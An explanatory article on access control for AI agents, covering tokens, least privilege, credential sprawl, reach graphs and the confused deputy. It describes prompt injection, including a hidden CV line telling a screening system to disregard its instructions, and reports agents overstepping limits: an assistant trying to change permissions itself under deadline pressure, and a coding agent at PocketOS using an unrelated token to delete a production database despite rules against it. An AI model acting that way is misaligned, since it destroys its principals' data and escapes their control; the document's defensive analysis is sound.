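# Limiting what AI systems can access: identity, permissions and enforcement at runtime

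## Identities, permissions and the checks between them

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may read, change or use what in a computer system. Its basic ideas come from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which stored many people's files. They now also apply to AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. An agent reads a company's email, edits its code or pays its invoices through accounts and keys that somebody gave it. What those accounts and keys allow largely determines how much harm follows when the agent makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it. Access control can therefore block harmful actions that an agent attempts despite its training.

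*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review the draft and sends the result to one designated recipient. Suppose a finance manager has asked for the report and the records are in her company's document store. A human assistant would need only a line or two of instruction, but for software, someone must first specify which records, reviewer and recipient she meant, in a form that a machine can check.

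### One request from start to finish

The assistant first opens one of the records. Here it is a principal, meaning anyone or anything that can hold permission, such as a person, a service or an agent. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial paper whose vocabulary the field still uses, also calls the principal the "unit of accountability", because a system can record events against the principal's name.

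The request arrives at the document store with a credential, a secret or signed token that the principal uses to prove who it is or what it may do. The store first authenticates the request by using the credential to establish who is asking. The next step, authorization, determines whether that principal may perform this operation on this record. This decision depends on a policy, a set of rules that might include "the report assistant may read files in the folder of approved records". Some component must then enforce the decision by handing over the file or refusing the request.

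*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assigns access decisions and their enforcement to different components. A policy decision point applies the rules and decides whether to grant access. A policy enforcement point stands between the principal and the resource, and opens, monitors and eventually closes the connection. The decision has no effect without the enforcement point, which controls only the traffic that passes through it. If the assistant can reach the same record by a second route, such as a backup copy on an open file server, the check at the document store won't stop it.

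### Accounts, keys and tokens

A user account belongs to a person, such as the finance manager, who logs in with a password and a code from her phone. A service account belongs to software. The job that backs up the company's records every night runs under one. An application programming interface (API) is the set of calls that a service accepts from other programs, and an API key is a secret string that a program sends with those calls. The assistant's developers might hold an API key for an outside service that draws charts. Service accounts and API keys are non-human identities, a term for any account or credential that belongs to software.

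A harder case arises when software has to act for a person inside a service where that person has an account. People used to give the software their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which specifies a protocol that replaces this practice, lists its problems. The outside application had to store the password, typically in clear text. It got far broader access than it needed, and the account owner could not limit what it accessed or for how long. The owner also could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them, and a break-in at any one exposed the password and everything it protected.

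OAuth gives the application an access token instead, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a person wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in to an authorization server that the photo site trusts, and she approves the request there. The server issues a token to the printing service, which presents it to the photo site and receives the photos without handling her password. The protocol also lets software act on its own behalf using only its own credentials, which would suit the nightly backup job.

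A token's scope lists what the token allows its holder to do. Each authorization server defines its own scope names, so a document store might have scopes called "records.read" and "records.write", and the assistant's token might carry only the first.

Many access tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion specification on this type of token, explain that anyone who holds a bearer token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Accepting a bearer token therefore establishes that the token is valid, but not how the sender got it. The sample token in the specification expires after 3,600 seconds, which limits a thief to an hour at most unless the thief also has the refresh token included in the sample. A refresh token is a second credential that the application can use to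 obtain new access tokens.

The error codes in that specification distinguish authentication from authorization. If the assistant presents an expired, revoked or malformed token, the store should return code 401 with the label "invalid_token", and the assistant may fetch a new token and try again. If the assistant presents a valid read token and asks to delete a record, the store should return code 403 with the label "insufficient_scope". Fetching another token of the same scope will not help, because the store accepts the token but the token does not permit deletion.

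### Least privilege, complete mediation and zero trust

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which recur in nearly all work on agents. One is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit damage, since a program that cannot delete files cannot delete them by accident. It also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible and fewer need an audit.

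Under the principle of complete mediation, a system must check every access to every object, so it needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Designers should also be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight of their principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one may still be sound, but it deserves careful review.

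Corporate networks long fell short of both. The usual design strongly protected the perimeter of the office network and gave anyone logged on inside it access to a broad collection of resources. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mix freely in the boarding area, all equally trusted. In such a network, an intruder who gets past the perimeter can move from system to system with little to stop them.

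Zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined while at the research firm Forrester, drops this assumption. Under zero trust, "network location alone does not imply trust", so a request from a server in the company's own building has to meet the same requirements as one from outside. Access to one resource does not automatically bring access to another. Enforcement points move as close as possible to the resources they guard, which shrinks the area where requests are trusted without another check. Rose and colleagues apply these rules to applications and other non-human entities too, so an agent is not trusted just because it runs on a company server.

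NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" is looser than complete mediation about how often access must be checked. It defines zero trust in terms of decisions for each request, but one of its tenets grants access for each session and allows the evaluation to have taken place "sometime recently". This makes little difference when a person opens a spreadsheet, but an agent can take many actions in one session that nobody had in mind when the session began.

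### What an agent adds

An administrator can find out which permissions the nightly backup job needs by reading its code, because its programmer wrote down every call it can make. Nobody can do this for an agent. According to Zhou and Zhang, the difference is that an agent puts together its course of action at runtime, from text that mixes instructions with outside observations. The user supplies a goal, and the agent picks an operation, looks at the result and revises its plan. The report assistant may discover that the approved records refer to an appendix in another folder, or that an outside service would summarise them faster. Reading the appendix and using the service are both sensible ways to get the report done, but they need different permissions.

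This makes least privilege awkward to apply, because nobody knows at the outset exactly what the job requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. An assistant with too few permissions halts at every unexpected folder, while one with too many can do things the manager never considered. The project planned in the paper would work with existing standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data sources, already uses OAuth as its primary authorization method, so agents that use MCP inherit the tokens and scopes described above, along with their weaknesses.

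Mixing instructions and data makes prompt injection possible, in which an AI system treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The Record, a news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to disregard its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. For the report assistant, one of the approved records might contain a line telling it to send a copy of the draft to a second address. The document store would be right to let the assistant read that record, but the assistant could then use its valid permissions to follow the instruction.

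Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, to train models to rank real instructions above anything in the data, and to mark which parts of the input are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects that all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the post as saying that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. (SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.) The NCSC's view is an expert judgement about a technology still under development, and better training may well make the attacks rarer. The post recommends treating the model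 as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate permissions and is tricked into misusing them by someone who lacks them.

If the judgement is right, limits on an agent have to hold even after somebody has fooled the model. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, test for this by asking whether an agent whose output an attacker completely controls is still unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. To meet that standard, a component outside the model has to decide whether to allow each action and enforce the decision. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells controls of this kind, but their reasoning does not depend on its product.

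### Authority, permission and reach

Delegated authority is what the user or organisation meant to let the agent do for this task. For the report assistant, it covers the approved records, one reviewer and one recipient. A permission is a rule in a particular system that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource. Reach is everything the agent can actually do, including through other credentials and services it can access.

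What a manager means to allow, what the assistant's permissions allow and what the assistant can reach can easily differ. The document store may not support a permission as narrow as "approved for this report", so an administrator lets the assistant read the whole finance folder, which is more than the manager meant. A colleague once saved a settings file there that contains an API key for the payroll system. The assistant can read the file, and if it can connect to the payroll system over the network and that system accepts the key from any caller, the assistant can now access payroll. Nobody wrote a rule that allows this, and a review of the assistant's permissions would show only "read, finance folder".

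Working out what an identity can access therefore takes more than reading a list of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of asking whether a user called O'Hara could get at a certain file in any way. One has to check whether O'Hara may open the file, then whether O'Hara may change the rule about who may open it, then whether O'Hara may change who may change that rule, and so on.

Dantuluri and Sundi measured the gap in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. They ran 2,000 randomised scenarios in which an attacker had taken over a sub-agent (an agent given part of a task by another agent). When the agents shared one broad bearer token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions every time. When each handover narrowed the permissions (attenuation), it could perform 1.5 on average, which was exactly its share of the task. The first result follows almost by definition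 from the set-up, and a real company's systems would be messier. The more useful observation is that a sub-agent's reach under a shared token grows with every system the company connects, while narrowed permissions keep it to the size of the task.

For the report assistant, Zhou and Zhang mark four places where permission is needed:

1. Reading. The assistant needs access to the source records.
2. Delegating. The reviewing agent is another principal with its own identity and credentials, and the assistant needs authority to share the draft with it.
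3. Using an outside service. The assistant can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and the second option discloses their contents to another party.
4. Sending. The report leaves the organisation, and its content, its recipient and any required approval all have to match what the manager agreed to.

Permission at one of these places does not carry over to the next. The right to open a document does not always include the right to send it, and an assistant that has an e-mail tool may still lack permission to send this report with it. Permission can also lapse during the work. The recipient's contact details may change while the message waits in a queue, or the manager may withdraw her approval. If the mail service fails to confirm delivery, the assistant cannot tell whether the report has gone out, and trying again may send it twice.

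## How weakly managed accounts and credentials give AI systems access

The report assistant could reach the payroll system because a colleague had saved a working key in the finance folder and nobody had dealt with it since. A company that managed the key well would have given it an owner, a person responsible for it, and recorded its purpose in an inventory. It would have limited the key's scope to one job, set an expiry date, and rotated the key, replacing it periodically so that old copies stopped working. It would also have removed the key when the job ended.

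These steps make up the life cycle of an identity. If a company skips one, it leaves behind access that an agent could find or use, and usually a gap in its records too. A log entry shows which credential came with a request, so it identifies the requester only if the company knows who holds that credential.

### Borrowed sessions and shared accounts

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a new kind of agent credential, lists what a coding agent typically inherits from a developer's computer: a key for logging in to other machines, an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, a cloud login and a token for publishing software packages. The developer may need all of these over a week, but an agent fixing one failing test needs very little of that access.

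Here the company skipped the first step of the life cycle, creating an identity for the agent. An administrator therefore can't give the agent a narrower scope than the developer's or switch it off without locking the developer out. Sharing an account also makes the log ambiguous, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the vendor Xage Security. An entry may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee did it, an agent did it on the employee's behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The NIST project that Booth and colleagues outline would look for ways to tell agents and people apart.

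When several agents share a service account, their access is separate from people's but not from one another's. Suppose the report assistant, an invoicing agent and a help-desk agent all use one account. The account needs permission for finance records, payments and support tickets, so each agent can do all three jobs. If the invoicing agent misbehaves, the administrator cannot revoke its access without also stopping the other two. OAuth was designed to fix the same problem with shared passwords.

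In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a test of his team's assistant, which filed requests for access to company applications. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the assistant tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing a request, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. Vuppala warns against giving such an assistant a shared administrator account, which is the fast way to make a demonstration work. With that account, the change could have gone through, and the log would show a service account making a legitimate-looking grant, but not who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

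### Keys that never expire

Many agent connections depend on static keys, which keep working until somebody revokes them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to agents. Of these, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis counted published servers, so it does not measure how much agent traffic each kind of server handles.

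GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how long exposed credentials keep working. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that had appeared in public code and that it had confirmed as working in 2022. More than 64% still worked. Among customers of its governance product, credentials overdue for replacement made up 60.4% of the problems the product flagged, which is different from the share of all credentials that were overdue. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing credentials, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

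Companies have a practical reason to put off rotating keys, because rotation can break systems that currently work. As GitGuardian explains, people copy a key into build systems, code repositories and settings, and share it with other teams and vendors. When the old key stops working, anything that still relies on an overlooked copy breaks.

If a nightly backup job and an agent both use the same bearer key, the service records the same credential for both, so the credential in the log doesn't show which of them made a request. A network address in the log may help, unless the agent runs on the same machine as the job.

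### Secrets in files, logs and web pages

A conventional program uses the credentials its programmer gave it, but an AI agent that runs into an error can look for others. Most workplaces have many unsecured credentials that an agent could find. Agents used credentials in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

In November 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages and collected secrets from infected machines. GitGuardian analysed the data and found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 still worked at the time of the analysis, and each of these appeared in about eight places on the same machine. About 59% of the machines were automated build servers, so the figures do not describe a typical laptop.

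GitGuardian also counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, up 34% on the year before. This rise does not show that developers became more careless, because public commits grew by 43% that year and the number of secrets per repository stayed about the same. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a threat analysis of how agents handle keys, warns against treating GitGuardian's count for 2024 as a census. The count depends on which secrets the detectors recognise and how the company handles duplicates, and a detected secret may no longer work. The paper quotes the 2024 count as 23.8 million, but GitGuardian now gives 21 million.

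In 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP, a protocol that connects AI agents to external tools and data, and 2,117 of them worked. Several popular setup guides have users put the key in the configuration file.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched a September 2025 crawl of about 10 million public websites for exposed credentials to 14 services, including Amazon's cloud, the payment company Stripe and GitHub. Their software flagged some 2 million candidates, of which 1,748 worked. Nearly all the rest were false matches, mostly tracking codes and similar strings that look like GitHub tokens. The 1,748 is a minimum because the researchers tested no other services, but the results show that an unchecked count can greatly overstate the number of working credentials.

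The working credentials had been public for 12 months on average. The 119 GitHub tokens among them gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, and one token alone gave access to 3,496. Within two weeks of Demir and colleagues writing to the affected organisations, about half of the exposures had disappeared from the web pages. But removing a key from a page does not disable copies that others have already made, and the number of credentials that still worked had fallen by only 26%.

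Agents can leak secrets in a way that ordinary programs cannot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied skills, which are downloadable packages of written instructions and scripts that equip an agent for a task. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026 and found that 520, or 3.1%, leaked credentials. Malicious skills accounted for 83 of these, and the other 437 leaked credentials through carelessness.

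Debugging output caused 73.5% of the issues in the careless group. For example, a programmer adds a line that prints a token to check that a login works. In an ordinary program, the token appears on a screen or in a log file, but an agent framework passes the printed text to the model, which can then reveal the token in response to a later question. Many skills also run with all the privileges of their host program, so a script for one service can read the keys for every other. The sample covers available skills, not installations, so the 3.1% is weak evidence of how often people run a leaking skill.

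Companies that host agents can also leave credentials and other data within the agents' reach. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that IBM researchers ran on two proprietary agent products in 2025. One product ran in a container (an isolated environment for a program) that could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories registered with the service. The other's container held certificates and the addresses of internal services, and its storage kept data from earlier sessions. The developers had relied on a cloud set-up that previously hosted ordinary applications.

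In all these cases, there is no inventory of credential copies, so nobody can remove or rotate the ones they don't know about. Logs don't make up for this because the evidence is split across separate systems. The document store may record that the report assistant read a settings file, and the payroll system may record a valid key, but neither entry shows that the key came from the file.

### Accounts that outlast their purpose

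The finance manager's departure would normally prompt someone to close her account, but the end of a software project may not prompt anyone to close the accounts it used. Suppose the company replaces the report assistant and its developers move to other work. The old service account still opens the document store, and the outside chart service still accepts the old API key. An agent that finds the key or the account's credentials in the project's abandoned code gains access that no longer serves any purpose.

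Activity now appears in the log under a name the current administrators don't recognize. They can't tell whether closing the account would stop an intruder or disrupt the monthly bookkeeping, so they leave it open. GitGuardian suggests that companies ask which non-human identities exist, who owns them and what they can access. Booth and colleagues list the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) standard as a possible way to create, update and revoke agent identities across many systems. It would save work, but someone would still have to notice that an agent is no longer in use.

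Deleting the key from the old code would not delete it from any copies of that code. Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 original repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies. Only revoking the key at the service that accepts it makes every copy of the key useless.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. PocketOS's founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting company, Railway, published its own soon afterwards (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The founder and Railway agree on the main events but disagree on what the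 broad permissions of the token the agent used imply about Railway.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. To do so, it looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request to Railway's API, which accepted the token and deleted the volume with the production data. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

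Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for PocketOS's services. He did not know that it could also delete volumes, and says he would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account scope, the widest that Railway offers. Railway's *Public API* documentation says that an account token can perform any API action its owner may perform, across all the owner's resources and workspaces.

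Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace or to a single environment within a project, so Crane went too far in concluding that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it can do everything. A token for the staging environment could not have touched production. But Railway's three ordinary types of token differ in which resources they cover but not in which operations they allow, so Crane's complaint holds on this narrower point. PocketOS needed a token for managing domains, and the documentation describes no token that can change domains and cannot delete volumes. A separate OAuth route offers finer permissions, though Railway intends it for outside applications that act for a user.

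| | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|
| Delegated authority | A routine task in the staging environment |
| Purpose of the token | Adding and removing custom domains |
| Permission the token carried | Any action open to its owner, across the whole account |
| Reach of the agent | Everything the token allowed, because the agent could read the file |

Scope was therefore one failure in managing the token. The token was also long-lived, and it sat in a file where nobody expected an agent to look. If it had expired soon after the domain work, the agent could not have used it. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request exactly as it would have treated one from a deployment script. The token identified the account, not the agent, so it could not show who or what had sent the request.

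Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. Crane says that both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. The rules were text for the model to read, and Railway's API could not enforce them. Crane later asked the agent for an explanation and published its response, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can write a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it describes what led to the request.

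Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard recoverable for 48 hours, but this safeguard did not cover deletions through the API, which took effect at once. Railway staff knew about the difference, since an employee explained it to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. After the request, PocketOS's regular backups also appeared to be gone. Crane went back to a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records and e-mails, while his customers' customers were arriving to pick up their cars.

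Railway later recovered all the data, which Crane did not know when he wrote. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. That delay would have made the incident a temporary interruption instead of a data loss, although it would not have reduced the token's permissions.

### Why broad grants persist

A token that is too narrow fails immediately and has to be fixed before work can go on, while one that is too broad keeps working, often for years. Two threads on Railway's support forum show how this pushes people towards broader tokens. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao's workspace token failed, and the problem was solved by following a reply that said to use an account token for the resources in question. In *api key with restricted scope*, pascal found that a project token could not look up a service's name directly, even though the service was within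 the token's scope, but could get the name by querying through the project. Few people with a deadline will look for a workaround like this when an account token works at the first attempt.

Writing about PocketOS, Abdelwahab admits that a narrower scope existed, but says that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" gave more access than the work required. People also misjudge how much access their existing tokens give. Demir and colleagues found an exposed GitHub token belonging to a developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which many manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer first told them that the token could only read public repositories, but when he checked, it had full access.

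Administrators have more reason to grant broad access when they can't predict what an agent will need. Booth and colleagues ask whether authorization policies could change automatically as an agent's circumstances change, for example when it gets new tools. Until systems can do this reliably, an administrator may well give an agent access to every folder at the start to avoid repeated requests later. Administrators hear about every task that stops for lack of permission, but the harm from overly broad access comes later, if at all, and may fall on someone else, as it did on the rental firms that didn't know the token existed.

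## How access passes from one connected service to the next

Nobody gave the coding agent at PocketOS permission to delete the production database, but it could read a file containing a token that gave access to the whole hosting account. A list of the agent's permissions would have included the file but not the account. To find this indirect access, somebody has to follow the connections between credentials and services. A convenient way to record these connections is a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges).

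### Calculating reach

Each node is a credential or a service, and the agent is the starting node. An edge runs from u to v when holding u lets a principal obtain or use v. A document connector therefore has an edge to every key saved in a file it can open, and each key has an edge to the service that accepts it. Every node v also has a set of permissions P(v), the operations that a principal who gets there can perform. The reach of an agent a is the union of these sets:

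Reach(a) = ⋃ P(v), over all nodes v reachable from a

The calculation starts with what the agent holds and adds every node one edge away. It repeats this from the new nodes until there are no more to add. It then merges the permissions, counting each operation once even if several nodes allow it.

In a hypothetical example, a company's agent has connectors to its mail system, document store and issue tracker. One document contains a key to the build service, which compiles and releases the company's software.

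| Node | How the agent gets there | Operations added |
|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | Granted by an administrator | 5 |
| Document connector | Granted by an administrator | 8 |
| Issue-tracker connector | Granted by an administrator | 7 |
| Build-service key | Saved in a document that the connector can open | 0 |
| Build service | Accepts the key | 200 |

The administrator granted 20 operations, but the agent can reach 220. Deleting the key from the document removes the edge between the document connector and the key, so the agent can reach only the original 20, even though its own permissions haven't changed.

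If a colleague had also e-mailed the key to the mailbox that the agent reads, deleting the key would still leave the agent a second path to the build service. Revoking the key closes both paths because it removes the edge between the key and the service. Some systems intentionally preserve access through a second path. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a delegation system in which an agent shared by several principals stays available after one permission is removed, as long as another valid path leads to it.

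The count of 220 is only a rough measure of danger, since one operation might list old builds and another might release software to customers. The count also depends on the graph having the right edges. If a firewall blocks the agent from the build service, the edge from the key is wrong and the count is too high. The count is too low when the graph omits a key that nobody knows about, which is the more likely error in a company without an inventory.

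The map also goes out of date, so a reach calculation describes only the connections that existed on the day the map was drawn. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for live MCP servers four times in July 2026. One scan confirmed 464 servers, and 193 of them (41.6%) were missing from the next scan three days later. Some may only have been offline temporarily, and a company's internal connections probably change more slowly.

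### How much each connector brings

In practice it is hard to keep each connector's access narrow. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of one e-mail thread. The mail connector can read the entire mailbox because its standard offers no narrower permission. The paper's design keeps this broad permission but adds a component that restricts the connector to that thread while it runs.

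MCP servers often offer more tools than a user wants. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server exposes over 90 tools, some of them high-risk, and most applications that connect to MCP servers give users no easy way to allow only a safe subset. Nearly all of these applications also add new tools automatically. If a server's operator adds a tool for deleting repositories, the agent can use it without the user's knowledge or approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes permissions growing in the same way, as new features request additional scopes and nobody removes the old ones when a feature is removed.

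*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found such excess in serverless applications, which are small cloud programs that run on demand. They held 418.75 permissions on average, about 270 times the 1.55 that their code used. These programs are not agents, but they held this many excess permissions even though, as with the nightly backup job, anyone could have worked out the right ones by reading the code.

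Automatic checks for excess permissions are still immature. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a checker that its developers tested on 491 attacks hidden in tool descriptions. It caught every attack whose benchmark entry explicitly indicated a capability, such as writing files, but about a quarter of the entries gave no such indication. Because every sample was an attack, the result is little evidence of how often the checker would wrongly flag a harmless tool. On a separate set of deliberately vulnerable servers, the checker's source-code analysis caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not yet parse JavaScript properly.

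Even an administrator with complete information may be unable to find the smallest sufficient grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) uses Google's and Microsoft's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. For example, an agent that has to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could use the scope "bigquery", which covers 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. It could instead use "cloud-platform.read-only", which covers 565 operations across 27 services but only allows reading. Neither set of operations contains the other, so the better choice depends on whether the company worries more about damage or disclosure.

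Xu found that 3.2% of tasks generated from Google's groupings of operations, and about 30% of those generated from Microsoft's, had no single smallest sufficient grant. Nobody knows how often working agents meet this problem. Xu also had six leading models choose among sufficient grants in 1,708 decisions. In 99% of them, the model picked a grant that contained no smaller sufficient one. But in 22.1%, it picked a grant that another option matched or beat on every measure of risk Xu used, such as the number of operations that change data. Models asked to choose their own access can apparently avoid permissions that are obviously unnecessary, but they do not reliably choose the least risky grant.

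Counting operations can mislead in another way. For the task of listing and creating permission grants in Microsoft's system, Xu found two minimal permissions, one covering 355 endpoints (addresses at which a service accepts requests) and the other 11. Microsoft rates both at its highest privilege level. The high rating makes sense because an agent that can create permission grants can add edges to the graph, so access to 11 endpoints may later lead to access to many more.

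### Whether a permission can spread

A computer can easily search a fixed graph, even one with millions of nodes. It is much harder to determine what a principal could reach after using its rights to create accounts, pass on permissions and change rules. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) formalized this question. They described a system as a matrix, with a row for each subject (roughly, a principal), a column for each object and, in each cell, the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the matrix. A typical command checks whether Sam owns a file and, if so, enters "read" in Joe's cell for that file.

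A command leaks a right when it enters the right in a matrix cell that did not already contain it. A leak may be harmless, since sharing a file counts as one. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak that right. Before testing for safety, one removes the subjects the owner trusts to hand out the right, because otherwise the answer would nearly always be "unsafe".

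Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. They wrote commands that simulate such a machine inside the matrix. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and rights record the cell's symbol and the machine's state. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary machine will reach that state, so none can determine in every case whether the right will leak.

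This means no program can take any set of access rules and always decide correctly whether it is safe. A company may still be able to prove that its own system is safe. Harrison and colleagues noted this and advised designers to study restricted or individual cases. The proof also doesn't apply to a system with a fixed limit on its accounts and files, as every real one has. Safety is decidable for such a system, but the computing time may grow so fast that finding the answer is impractical. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for systems whose commands each make a single change, but they considered such systems too restricted to be of much use. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a mistake in the proof of how hard it is to decide safety in that case.

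Many workplace systems let the owner of a file decide who can access it, which is called discretionary access control. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable in such systems. They give an algorithm for deciding safety in an early and fairly general scheme of this type. Its running time grows with the cube of the system's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by about eight. The 1976 result is therefore not a reason for a company that shares files this way to skip the check.

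The take-grant model gets an even faster answer by fixing the rules in advance. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, published an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. As Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets them out, the rules for moving rights are:

- Take: if x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over z.
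- Grant: if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- Create: x can make a new node and give itself rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it holds.

If an agent has the "take" right over a password vault, and the vault holds the right to read payroll, the agent can acquire that right by following two edges in the access graph. Bishop shows that when a chain of "take" or "grant" edges, pointing in either direction, connects a group of subjects, any of them can obtain a right that another holds, provided they cooperate. A separate, equally fast test determines whether a right can be stolen, meaning that someone can obtain it without any of its original holders giving it away.

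It is a strong assumption that people will cooperate, since two employees may refuse to pass each other their rights. But it is prudent to assume that an agent will cooperate with anybody if it follows instructions in the text it reads.

Real systems have conditions that these four rules leave out, such as an expiry date or a manager's approval. A company could ignore the conditions and treat every transfer as possible, which would overstate how far access can spread but wouldn't miss any path in the graph. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis that applied the model to an existing computer system, concludes that the model can reveal security flaws in real systems if suitably extended. But the fast algorithm won't find keys that nobody has recorded, so most of the work is still in drawing the graph.

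Bishop also distinguishes rights from information. Someone who sees a document on a colleague's screen learns its contents without gaining the right to open it. Likewise, when an agent posts a summary of a private file in a shared channel, everyone there learns some of the file's contents, even though no permissions change. Preventing this requires controls on the data itself.

Removing trusted subjects before the test is also flawed because, as Li and Tripunitara point out, a trusted subject that never starts a transfer of rights may still serve as an intermediary in one. If a company deletes its well-behaved programs from the graph, it also deletes every path that runs through them.

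### The confused deputy

A trusted program became such an intermediary at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells the story, which he calls nearly true, of events about eleven years earlier:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run, in a system directory.
2. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in the same directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.
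3. The file with the company's billing records was in that directory too.
4. Users could tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had permission and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

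The user could not have written to the billing file directly, and the operating system applied its rules correctly. The compiler's code had also been correct until step 2, when the new permission made a previously harmless feature dangerous. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had its own permission for the statistics file and its user's permission for the output file, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

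The obvious repairs do not work. If the compiler refused to write to the billing file, the other sensitive files in the directory would stay exposed. If it refused to write anywhere in the directory, it would turn away users with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy's colleagues added a command that let a program state whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. The rules for opening a file had also grown more complex with each new case, and the last version Hardy wrote down joined its conditions with fourteen "ands" and "ors".

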